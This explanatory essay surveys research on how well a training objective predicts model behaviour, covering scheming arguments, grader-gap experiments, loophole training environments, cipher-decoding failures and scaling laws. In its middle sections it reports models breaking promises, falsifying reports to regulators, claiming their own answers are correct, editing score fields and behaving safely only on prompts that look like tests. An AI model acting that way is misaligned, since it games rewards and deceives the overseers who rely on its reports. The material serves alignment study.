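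The parody is weaker against goal misgeneralisation than against the strict counting argument. A network that has memorised its answers fails on ordinary test data, but the CoinRun agent did well on new levels as long as the coin was at the end. An agent that seeks red things or a high score also follows a general rule. The success of deep learning shows that training tends to produce general rules rather than memorised answers, but not which general rule it tends to produce when several fit. But the coin experiment gives Belrose and Pope some support, since a few varied levels were enough to produce the intended rule instead of a bizarre one.

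Their second objection is that talk of inner goals is misleading. On their view, a model learns many habits that different contexts activate, and a goal is just a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that generates N operation plans with a language model and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. This system searches for plans that score well by an internal criterion. If N were very large, it would find plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating theatre forever and never operate, but it wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital's managers.

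This is a good reason not to assume that every search procedure leads to a coherent plan to gain power, and a model's errors may not follow any consistent goal. It is less reassuring about safety in general, because a model without such a plan can still fail the people who rely on it. Belrose and Pope say that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. The dispute is about how those systems would behave in other situations. Counting arguments justify taking scheming seriously when we know little about what training favours, but they can't supply a probability for it.

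### Prediction as a simple goal

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) make a more optimistic argument from inductive bias about models trained purely on prediction. Such a model needs a detailed world model to do well, whatever its goal is, so the goal adds only the description it needs on top of that world model. "Predict the next token" needs little extra description, while "satisfy human preferences" needs much more because the description has to pick out human preferences from everything else in the world.

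Suppose, using invented numbers, that human preferences take 10,000 extra bits to specify and the simplest long-term goal takes 100. If training favors short descriptions, the deceptive model has a large advantage because it can have the 100-bit goal and infer during training what people want to see. If the intended goal is prediction and also takes about 100 bits, that advantage disappears.

The paper also argues that a pure predictor gains little, at first, from knowing that it is a model in training. The pretraining objective doesn't directly reward anything beyond the next prediction, while a deceptive model has to care about the future. The paper concludes that prediction is, to its authors' knowledge, the easiest goal to instil.

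They also identify a serious complication, which is that a predictor needs some rule for what it is predicting. They call this rule its camera. For a language model, the camera is the whole process that turned events in the world into the training text. Many different rules fit that text. One is "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". Another is "whatever is most likely to be the source of my inputs", which could produce very different predictions once the model is in use. A deceptive model doesn't have to store such a rule, because it can infer whichever one serves its goal. The comparison between predictors and deceptive models therefore depends on how complicated the cameras are, and nobody has measured that. They say that people who know only that a model was trained on prediction can't safely do anything with it, since its behaviour off-distribution could be arbitrary.

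Later training may also undo the advantage. Reinforcement learning could turn the machinery that a model uses to predict people's plans into a way of choosing its own actions. A more hopeful possibility is that reinforcement learning only changes which kind of text the model predicts, for instance what a very helpful assistant would write. There is a mathematical case for this when developers penalise the model for moving away from its pretrained probabilities. The best probability for each answer is then proportional to

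pretrained probability × e^(reward/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This is the rule for updating a prediction on new evidence, with the reward as the evidence. Suppose the pretrained model gives a helpful answer 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a helpful answer and 0 for any other. With β = 1, the share of helpful answers rises to 23%, and with β = 0.25 to 86%. As the penalty approaches zero, only the answers with the highest reward survive.

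Even then, the reward doesn't determine what the model is predicting, because "a helpful AI" and "an AI pretending to be helpful" could both produce the rewarded answers. The formula also describes only the ideal result of training, not the internal procedure that reaches it. The case for an easily learned goal is therefore fairly good for base models but much less certain for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

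### Measuring the grader gap

Højmark and colleagues found a way to test what reinforcement learning does to a model's goal. A model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers behave alike while the grader and the developers agree. The researchers therefore changed what the model had learned about each of them. They did this in four steps:

1. They generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents about a fictional world in which, for example, graders reward one style of Python code and users prefer another.
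2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning the preferences.
4. They compared how often each copy used the first style.

The documents described only what people and graders prefer, and never showed a model acting on it, so the copies couldn't simply imitate an example. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as

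grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the other party prefers it

If the first copy uses the style in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

The experiment needs two parties whose preferences conflict. In earlier trials, the researchers gave a model documents about only one party, and it inferred that the others wanted the same thing, so a shift towards the grader's style could have been an attempt to please the user. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well either, because models sometimes recognise the conflict as a test and side with the user for that reason.

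The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement-learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 model for capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. On average over 14 kinds of task, the grader's influence relative to each of the other three grew during the run. The balance among those three changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints weren't just more responsive to documents in general. The increase in the grader's influence was clear on two of the four main tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

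Quotation marks and loops are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish the work without it. These are the rates at which the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Grader gap |
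|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high in the first condition as in the second for the early checkpoint, and about 68 times as high for the late one. A second task, in which the model can falsify reports to regulators, gave the same pattern. The late checkpoint's rate of 87% was close to its rate before it saw any of these documents, so the documents didn't make it willing to lie. It mostly stopped when it had learned that the grader wanted honesty.

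To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On the other tasks, it mostly did so for two, but the version trained to please users appeared to slightly favour the grader, as the original model had before this training.

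The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. Fine-tuning may have changed the copies in other ways, and the researchers had to adjust their documents repeatedly before the method worked reliably. These problems make the size of any single gap uncertain, but they explain less of the gap's growth because every checkpoint received the same treatment.

### Closer to the score, further from the intention

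During the o3 run, the learned goal seems to have moved closer to the objective as scored but further from what the developers intended. The objective was to earn reward from a grader, and the later model responded more to what it had learned about graders. In that sense, the result doesn't prove that the learned goal drifts away from the objective as training continues.

This makes the model easier to predict on this task for someone who knows what the grader rewards. Suppose an observer forecasts that the model will break its promise whenever it has learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and keep it otherwise. Averaged over the two conditions, this forecast is right 58% of the time for the early checkpoint and 89% for the late one, so the prediction shortfall narrowed during training.

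The improvement applies only when the observer knows what the model has learned about its grader. In ordinary use there may be no grader, in which case a wish to satisfy one doesn't determine what the model should do. The model may also see signs of a grader where none exists. Højmark and colleagues describe a late checkpoint that answered 4 when asked for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers.

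The result also doesn't show that reward is the model's final goal. The measure compares only the parties the researchers chose, so something else might influence the model more than any of them. It can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another goal, although the two could behave very differently when nobody is grading. The o3 run does show a measurable movement towards the grader, and Højmark and colleagues expect this to continue as companies use more reinforcement learning. They note that Anthropic has found related signs in its own models. In Claude Fable 5, internal activity that distinguishes easily exploited training tasks from others became stronger during training, and suppressing the model's representation of the grader lowered its reward.

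### Loopholes in training

If a model learns to pursue the score, flaws in the scoring matter. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes 2026 experiments in which a team led by Pin-Yu Chen planted loopholes in four training environments and trained language models with ordinary reinforcement learning. None of the instructions told the models to cheat.

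In the first environment, harmful and harmless requests came in different writing styles. The models learned to use the style as a cue, so they behaved safely on prompts that looked like a test but not on prompts that looked like real use. In the second, models answered questions and reported whether their own answers were correct, with occasional audits. When audits were rare, the models learned to always report that their answers were correct. The third rewarded summaries for sharing words with a reference text, and the models learned to write summaries that scored well but were less useful. In the fourth, models submitted code in a file that also contained a field for the score, and they learned to change the score.

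The audit environment shows how easily a reward can favour lying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model earns 1 point for reporting a correct answer and nothing for admitting a wrong one, and that an audit happens with probability a and costs a liar c points. A false report is then worth

(1 − a) − a × c

With audits 10% of the time and a penalty c of 2, lying gains an average of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points. Lying stops raising the score only when the audit rate exceeds 1/(1 + c), which here is one in three.

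Anyone who knew these rules could have predicted the false reports, the summaries and the altered scores without looking inside the model. In these three environments, the behaviour followed the objective closely, but the objective poorly described what the developers wanted. The writing-style environment is more like the red doors, because the models picked up a feature that happened to accompany the tests.

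IBM reports that models often found an exploit by chance, were rewarded for it and then used it more and more. Exploits became more common as the models grew more capable, often while their performance on the real task was also improving, so a developer who watched only the scores could miss them. But the researchers had planted the loopholes, so the experiments can't show how common such flaws are in real training. Højmark and colleagues cite similar evidence from outside the laboratory. In an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the testing organisation METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model in that type of test.

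It is less certain how far such habits spread. IBM found that models trained on one exploit often discovered others faster, and that a student model could learn to cheat from a teacher's outputs. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in coding environments that rewarded cheating. The average grader gap for a choice between two ways of writing loops rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. They think this suggests the models had learned a broad tendency to satisfy graders. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, a post about training the same two base models on exploitable coding tasks, reports that its models learned a wide range of tricks and a slight preference for using them, but not a general disposition to cheat.

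## How far the objective predicts behaviour

If the training objective becomes a poorer guide to behaviour as models grow more capable, forecasts based on it should get worse with each new generation. Researchers at Princeton University published such forecasts in 2023 and later repeated some of their tests on a stronger model. The forecasts did fairly well, and this is the closest anyone has come to testing the claim directly.

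### Failures predicted from next-word prediction

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, borrow their method from biology. Some birds bury seeds and dig them up months later, so one would expect them to have a good memory for places. Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds, do beat scrub jays on tests of spatial memory, and scrub jays are relatives that depend much less on stored food. The researchers similarly ask what problem a language model developed to solve, and then look for tasks where the habits that solve that problem would get in the way. ("Autoregression" is another name for next-token prediction.)

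"Embers of Autoregression" derives three predictions about language models from their training task of predicting the next word of internet text. A model should do better on tasks that are common in that text than on equally difficult rare ones. It should also do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text and, to a lesser extent, when the question is. The predictions apply even to tasks with exactly one right answer, where likelihood ought to make no difference.

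Decoding a shift cipher is a task of this kind. The cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. Rot-13 uses a shift of 13, so "Well" becomes "Jryy". GPT-4 correctly decoded a rot-13 message that read "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Counting back 12 places is no harder than counting back 13, but rot-13 is over 100 times as common in internet text.

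The wrong answer has the right number of words, and its first four words have the right number of letters. GPT-4 seems to have worked out roughly how long the words were and filled in a plausible sentence. We would expect this kind of error if the likelihood of the answer matters, and the researchers tested this by varying how likely the hidden text was. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words.

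Bayes' rule explains why likelihood can affect a task with one right answer:

probability of answer given message ∝ probability of message given answer × probability of answer

For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second has no effect. With an imperfect decoder, the message might favour the right answer over its closest rival by only 100 to 1. The right answer then gets a probability of 99% if the two sentences are equally common, but 9% if the rival is 1,000 times as common.

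The rot-13 cipher allows another check. It shifts each letter 13 places through the 26-letter alphabet, so encoding and decoding are the same operation, and the cipher itself gives no reason to expect a difference in accuracy. But GPT-4 encoded likely sentences correctly only 21% of the time, less often than it decoded them. Encoding produces gibberish, which is unlikely text whatever the original sentence.

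The same pattern appeared in other tasks:

| Task for GPT-4 | Likely or common case | Unlikely or rare case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13, by likelihood of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words, by likelihood of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, by how common the variant is | 42% | 23% |
| Encode in rot-13, by likelihood of the input | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the wrong answer when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead.

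Making these forecasts required no knowledge of GPT-4's internal algorithms, but it did require some knowledge of the training data, because the loss formula doesn't determine how popular rot-13 is on the internet. The forecasts also gave only the direction of each effect, and nobody could have calculated 51% and 13% from the objective. Because the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which models make mistakes, the results are weak evidence of how often likelihood causes errors in everyday use.

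### From GPT-4 to o1

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, an early reasoning model from 2024, to work through a problem in steps before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) saw reasons why this new objective might have removed the sensitivity to likelihood, and why o1's earlier training on next-word prediction might have preserved it.

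For o1, the difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. Scores this close to perfect leave little room for a difference to show, and it reappeared when the researchers made two of the tasks harder. Given words that all began with "i", o1 sorted them into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. It also decoded shift ciphers more accurately with a shift of 13 than with 12 when the hidden sentences were less likely. On acronyms, o1 used far more tokens for the rare version to reach nearly the same score.

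The likelihood of the answer still had a large effect on accuracy at decoding ciphers:

| Model | Least likely answers | Most likely answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13% | 51% | 38 points |
| o1 | 47% | 92% | 45 points |

The effect of an answer's likelihood shrank from GPT-4 to o1 when measured by accuracy, but grew when measured by errors. GPT-4 was 3.9 times as accurate on the most likely answers as on the least likely, while o1 was only 2.0 times as accurate. GPT-4 made 1.8 times as many errors on the least likely answers as on the most likely, while o1 made 6.6 times as many.

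Brier scores, which are lower for better forecasts, help show how the prediction shortfall changes with capability. With equal numbers of messages from the two columns, an observer who knows only a model's average accuracy scores 0.218 for GPT-4 and 0.212 for o1. An observer who also knows the model's accuracy on each kind of message scores 0.182 and 0.161. Knowing about likelihood therefore improved the forecast by 0.036 for GPT-4 and 0.051 for o1, the stronger model. On this task, likelihood, the factor researchers had identified from the objective, became slightly more useful for prediction as capability rose.

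Tests on later models are more scattered. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o had to decode the meaningless words "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. The correct result is "rakibo zlmqwe". GPT-4o explained the method correctly but wrote "ranker zlmqwe", turning the first word into an English one. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested automatically written instructions on shift ciphers and found that they helped most with uncommon shifts. They also helped some weaker reasoning models, including o3-mini at its low setting, so those models had not fully mastered the task either. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) proposes a cleaner test, using messages that give no real evidence for any particular shift, so that the model's guess shows which shifts it favours in advance.

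Comparing GPT-4 with o1 is a seriously confounded test of whether the gap widens with capability, because the two models also differ in post-training and in how much they write before answering. To isolate capability, researchers would have to make a model more capable while keeping its sequence of training objectives the same. Later models may also have trained on text about these experiments.

McCoy and colleagues sensibly conclude that a full analysis has to consider every kind of optimisation applied to a model, but this makes the forecasts less definite. Training on reasoning should produce good performance on ciphers, and training on next-word prediction should produce sensitivity to likelihood. o1 showed both, but almost any mixture of the two would have fitted the forecasts. McCoy and colleagues also suggest letting models run Python code as a possible remedy for this sensitivity.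 A program that shifts letters works equally well on likely and unlikely sentences, so a forecast based on next-word prediction would fail for a model that used one, unless the forecaster knew about the program.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Researchers can forecast the loss itself much more precisely than any of these errors. According to Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, training loss falls predictably as developers increase the model's size, the amount of data and the computation. For size alone, the part of the loss that training can remove roughly follows

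loss ∝ N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters. If α were 0.1, each tenfold increase in size would cut this part of the loss by about 21%. On a graph with logarithmic axes the points form a straight line, so developers can fit the line to small models and extend it to a large one before they pay for the training.

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues pointed out how little a model's loss reveals about its particular abilities. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit addition problems right, while the largest, with 175 billion parameters, got about 80% right. The loss fell smoothly across the same range of sizes.

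Simple arithmetic shows how a smooth fall in loss can produce a jump in ability. Suppose that an answer takes ten tokens, all of which must be right, and that the model produces each correct token with probability p:

| Probability per token (p) | Loss per token | Whole answer right (p¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 90% |

Someone who knew p for this task could forecast the jump. But developers usually forecast the average loss over a huge body of text, and such sums are a tiny part of it. The average could fall as forecast whether the model was learning addition or something else.

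The loss is also harder to forecast over time than for a planned training run. In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of its base models, plotted by release date. At the rate of decline in loss that Cotra and Denain calculated for 2022 to 2025, the typical probability that a model gave to the true next token rose by about 2% a year. At the rate since February 2026, it rises by about 17% a year. Extending the earlier trend would have badly underestimated the 2026 models.

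This failure doesn't refute the scaling laws, which relate loss to model size, data and computation for a given training method. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same graph plotted against training computation, which would help to separate the effects of larger training runs from those of better methods. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at about the same time. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR's analysis for omitting it. If this explanation is right, the bend reflects one company's history and could not have been predicted from the objective.

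Benchmark scores began improving faster almost two years before OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on an index that combines many benchmarks. Growth in that score accelerated by about 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and the leading companies turned to reinforcement learning. The comparison is imperfect because the index covers many companies and the loss record covers only one.

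The loss still contains a good deal of information about general ability. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, November 2026) analysed 19 open reasoning models with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. (Perplexity is another way to express the next-token loss.) The loss of a model's base model and the model's release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores on the Epoch index. The results were similar whether loss was measured on code, web pages or other text. This partly answers a worry that OpenAI's figures, measured only on code, might exaggerate progress because recent models train on more code.

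Among models with the same loss, however, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points for the best open models overall. The release date in Ivanov's formula stands in for whatever produced that rise, including better post-training, without identifying the cause. He also fitted the formula to models whose scores he already had, which is easier than forecasting the scores of new ones.

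Pachocki proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards. As Kaplan describes the plan, companies would agree on loss limits and not train past each one until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Ivanov estimates that a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if his results carry over to closed models. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

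Ivanov gives a deliberately unrealistic example of a capable model with infinite loss. If a model always assigns zero probability to the letter Z, its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z, because −log 0 is infinite, but it could be arbitrarily capable at everything else.

### Systematic and inconsistent failures

So far, the forecasts have been about whether a model succeeds. When it fails, it may fail in the same way every time or differently on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two. They ran the same model on the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

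error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is how much the answers differ from one attempt to the next. The study mainly measures error-incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 half the time has the same squared error, but its answers average 10, so all of the error is variance and its incoherence is 1. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version based on KL divergence, and two other versions gave similar results.

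Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025. The tasks included answering questions about science, general knowledge and safety, and repairing real software. The clearest result was that variance made up a larger share of the models' error on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could have explained why longer reasoning went with more inconsistency. To test this, the researchers compared attempts at the same question, split at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much more inconsistent. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the inconsistency, so extra thinking time does not seem to be harmful in itself. Unusually long attempts may be ones in which the reasoning has already gone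 wrong.

Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence (the share of error due to variance) stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Accuracy improved with size at every difficulty level. Incoherence can rise while a model improves if bias² falls by a larger proportion than variance. For example, if bias² drops from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, total error falls from 10 to 3, but incoherence rises from 40% to 67%.

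Researchers trained small transformers of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which means they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. This gives some reason to doubt that a learned optimiser would pursue its goal competently, though the task was artificial and the networks were copying each step of a procedure they had been shown.

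### Why inconsistent failures are hard to forecast

If a model fails on a fraction p of identical attempts, even an observer who knows p exactly cannot get an average Brier score better than

p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.5, the limit is 0.25, which is no better than always answering 50%. The training objective can at most help estimate p. Neither the objective nor the training data contains information about which attempt will go wrong.

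Behaviour is harder to predict on long tasks. If a model has a 1% chance of a random slip at each of 100 steps, and never corrects itself, it completes the task without a slip only 37% of the time. An observer can predict that most runs will contain an error, but not where it will occur or what it will lead to. When failures are rare, a forecast can also score well without identifying which runs will fail. If a model fails at random on 5% of runs, a constant forecast of 5% gives an excellent Brier score of 0.048.

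Part of the prediction shortfall comes from variance between attempts, not from hidden algorithms or goals. Developers can reduce this part without understanding the model by averaging several independent attempts. The average of four attempts has a quarter of the variance of one. Hägele and colleagues found that combining attempts reduced incoherence, but they note that this may be impractical when a model takes actions it cannot undo.

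"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Its example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. On this view, developers should worry relatively more about rewarding the wrong thing in training, which causes consistent errors, and less about a perfect optimiser with its own goal.

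The measurements support this conclusion only in part. A model's behaviour can vary between attempts without the model being confused within any of them. If a model skilfully deceived its user in half its runs and behaved honestly in the rest, it would count as highly incoherent because its behaviour varied so much, but each deceptive run would be a competent pursuit of the wrong goal. Bias, in turn, need not involve a goal. A model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle has pure bias, and so would one that always decoded a cipher into the same wrong but more likely sentence.

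Some of the variance may not be failure either. For open-ended safety questions, the researchers measured how much the meaning of the answers varied, and two quite different answers can both be acceptable. They acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined target, such as a correct option or a set of software tests, which limits what it can show about open-ended or hidden goals. This limitation matters most for the models that worry alignment researchers, because a model that concealed its goal would try to answer exam questions correctly, and its few errors would reveal nothing about that goal.

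If total error falls far enough, behaviour can become more predictable even while variance makes up a larger share of that error, as in the example where variance fell from 4 to 2. Whether behaviour has become harder to forecast depends on the absolute variance on the tasks people give the model, and those tasks get longer and harder as models improve.

### What an observer can forecast from the objective

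The success of a forecast depends heavily on which behaviour it concerns:

| Behaviour | Forecast from the objective | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on familiar text | Very good, for a fixed training method | Training acts on this quantity directly |
| Answers on tasks the model has mastered | Good | The task itself determines the right answer |
| Which questions cause more errors | Fair, and only in direction | Habits from prediction carry over to other tasks |
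| Overall ability | Fair | Later training adds ability that pretraining loss does not measure |
| Which specific abilities appear, and when | Poor | Many combinations of abilities give the same average loss |
| Which of two goals a model follows when they conflict | Poor | Both goals earned the same score in training |
| Which attempt at a task will fail | None | The outcome varies between identical attempts |

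Greater capability moves tasks from one row to another. Decoding ciphers was in the third row for GPT-4, but it moves to the second for any model that can do it perfectly. An observer can then predict the model's output from the right answer, without knowing anything about next-word prediction. Similarly, larger models rhyme more reliably, even though they plan their rhymes by a more elaborate method.

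For tasks with a clear standard of success, the evidence favours critics of the claim that the gap widens as models grow more capable. The claim's defenders have a better case where several aims would have earned the same reward, because greater skill doesn't settle which one a model pursues, as the red-door maze showed.

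## What training data and internal inspection add to prediction

Someone who knows only that an agent earned its reward at red doors can't predict whether it will head for a blue door or a red chair. But a developer also has the training mazes, the agent's weights, and copies of the agent saved at different points in training, any of which might help answer the question.

Knowing what a model learned early in training can make its final algorithm much easier to predict. For GPT-2 models trained on the shuffle task, someone who knew only the objective had a 50% chance of guessing which of two algorithms a model would use. Someone who also knew that the model had first learned to report only whether a shuffle was even or odd could predict its algorithm with near certainty.

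### Data and the simplest solution that fits

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that patterns in the training data shape a network's internal structure, which determines how it treats new inputs. On their account, most alignment techniques work indirectly, by changing the data the network effectively learns from. Patterns that explain more of the data tend to take hold earlier and more firmly. Small transformers, for example, first learn which token tends to follow which, then longer sequences, and later how to match nested brackets.

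That order helps predict the early stages of training, but not which of two solutions a network will learn when both fit the data equally well. The paper uses singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning developed by Sumio Watanabe, for that question. The theory measures how far the weights can move from each solution before the loss rises.

Imagine a network with a single weight w and two solutions, at w = −1 and w = 1. Both have a loss of zero, but the loss rises differently around them:

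near the first: loss = (w + 1)²

near the second: loss = (w − 1)⁴

Suppose that any loss up to 0.0001 is acceptable. The first solution then allows weights within 0.01 of −1, and the second allows weights within 0.1 of 1, which is ten times as much room. If the limit drops to 0.00000001, the second solution has a hundred times as much room. In general, the room shrinks in proportion to

limit^λ

where λ, the local learning coefficient, is 1/2 for the first solution and 1/4 for the second. A lower λ means a simpler solution, in the sense that it works without such precise weights.

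The theory's main results concern Bayesian inference, which gives every possible setting of the weights a probability and updates these probabilities as data arrive. More data has much the same effect as a tighter limit on the loss. For two solutions with equal loss, after n examples,

odds in favour of the simpler solution ≈ n^(difference in λ)

With 10,000 examples, a difference of 1/4 gives odds of about 10 to 1, and a difference of 2 gives odds of 100 million to 1. So more data of the same kind makes a Bayesian learner favor the simpler solution more strongly, whether or not that is the solution the developers wanted. If "go to red things" is simpler than "go to doors", another 10,000 mazes with red doors will strengthen the wrong goal.

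Data that separate the two goals can reverse this. Suppose one maze in 100 has a blue door, and the red-seeking solution has an extra loss of 1 there, or 0.01 on average. If its λ is lower by 2, the logarithm of the odds in its favour is roughly

2 × log n − 0.01 × n

After 1,000 mazes this is 3.8, so the learner still favours red things by about 45 to 1. The two solutions are equally favoured at around 1,460 mazes, and by 10,000 the learner is practically certain to seek doors. A learner can therefore prefer a simple wrong solution for some time after the data contradict it. The calculation fits the CoinRun result, where moving the coin in a couple of percent of levels was largely enough. But CoinRun used reinforcement learning, where the agent's actions affect its training data, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say the theory still has to be extended to that case.

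Watanabe's results are theorems about Bayesian learners with a lot of data. Real training uses gradient descent, which follows one path through the possible weights. Gradient descent may move between solutions in the order a Bayesian learner would, but this is a hypothesis. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one supporting experiment, in which small transformers first approached a general solution and later settled on memorisation, which had a lower loss and a higher estimated λ. The adding network fits the hypothesis less well, because it memorised its sums long before it learned the trigonometric solution. If that solution is the simpler one, a Bayesian learner with that much data should have favoured it from the start.

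The paper also argues that dangerous shortcuts may be simpler than the intended behaviour, because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture, because nobody knows the relevant values of λ. It is also hard to use for prediction. λ is defined for a particular setting of the weights, so a researcher has to find both solutions before comparing them, and the theory doesn't identify candidates.

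### Inferring what the reward encouraged

A developer who has saved checkpoints during training can look at how the model's answers changed. This is useful when the reward comes from a reward model, a network that scores answers in place of human raters, because nobody wrote down exactly what it rewards. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, introduced a method called Obj-Disco that describes the reward in ordinary language:

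1. Collect answers to the same prompts from every checkpoint.
2. Find the prompts where the objectives listed so far do worst at explaining the reward.
3. Show a language model how the answers to those prompts changed, and have it suggest objectives that would explain the change.
4. Pick the suggestion that leaves the least reward unexplained.
5. Add it to the list if other language models can score answers from its description alone, and if the scores follow a smooth trend over training.
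6. Repeat until the list has as many objectives as the user asked for.

The result is a short list of objectives with weights. In one trial, on a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness, the weights were 0.35 for clear and specific advice, 0.27 for length and 0.08 for greater permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts. Each objective is scored from 0 to 1, so an answer that rises from 0.2 to 0.8 on length gains 0.27 × 0.6 ≈ 0.16. Its score for clear and specific advice would have to rise by about 0.46 to produce the same gain. A developer who read this list would expect a model trained with this reward model to pad its answers and occasionally help with things it ought to refuse.

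To check such lists, the researchers trained new models on them. These models consistently earned more than 90% of the reward earned by models trained on the original signal. Models can earn the same reward with different behaviour, though, and this figure greatly overstates how much of the original behaviour the lists capture. When people saw an answer from the original model and picked the most similar of four alternatives, they chose the one based on Obj-Disco 35.6% of the time, which is better than chance (25%) and the best competing method (27.1%).

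The helpfulness case is the best evidence that the method can reveal something developers didn't look for. The method found a misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 trials. A list of 15 objectives written in advance found one in 44.1%, and showing a language model a random sample of answers revealed none. At that rate, a single run of the method would miss the problem about 41% of the time, and three independent runs would all miss it about 7% of the time. More runs also produce more false alarms, since another language model decided which objectives counted as misaligned.

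Using the intermediate checkpoints helped in a small comparison. The full method found the problem in three of four trials, while a version that used only the first and last checkpoints found it in one.

Obj-Disco produces its results late for a forecasting tool, since it needs the reward signal and a finished series of checkpoints. Chen and colleagues suggest a version that would run during training, and the smooth trends should allow forecasts of at least the next checkpoint. Obj-Disco's list also describes what was rewarded, which may differ from what the model pursues. A model that wrote long answers out of habit and one that did so to please its grader could produce the same list. The grader-gap experiment on o3 was designed to distinguish such cases.

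### Are larger models harder to read?

Inspecting the weights could in principle show directly what goal a model has learned. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that this gap may widen as models grow. Unlike the description gap, it depends on the state of research, so it can shrink even as models become more complicated.

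For years, most researchers thought that individual neurons were a poor starting point for understanding a network. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts and studied that network instead, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Claude's rhymes.

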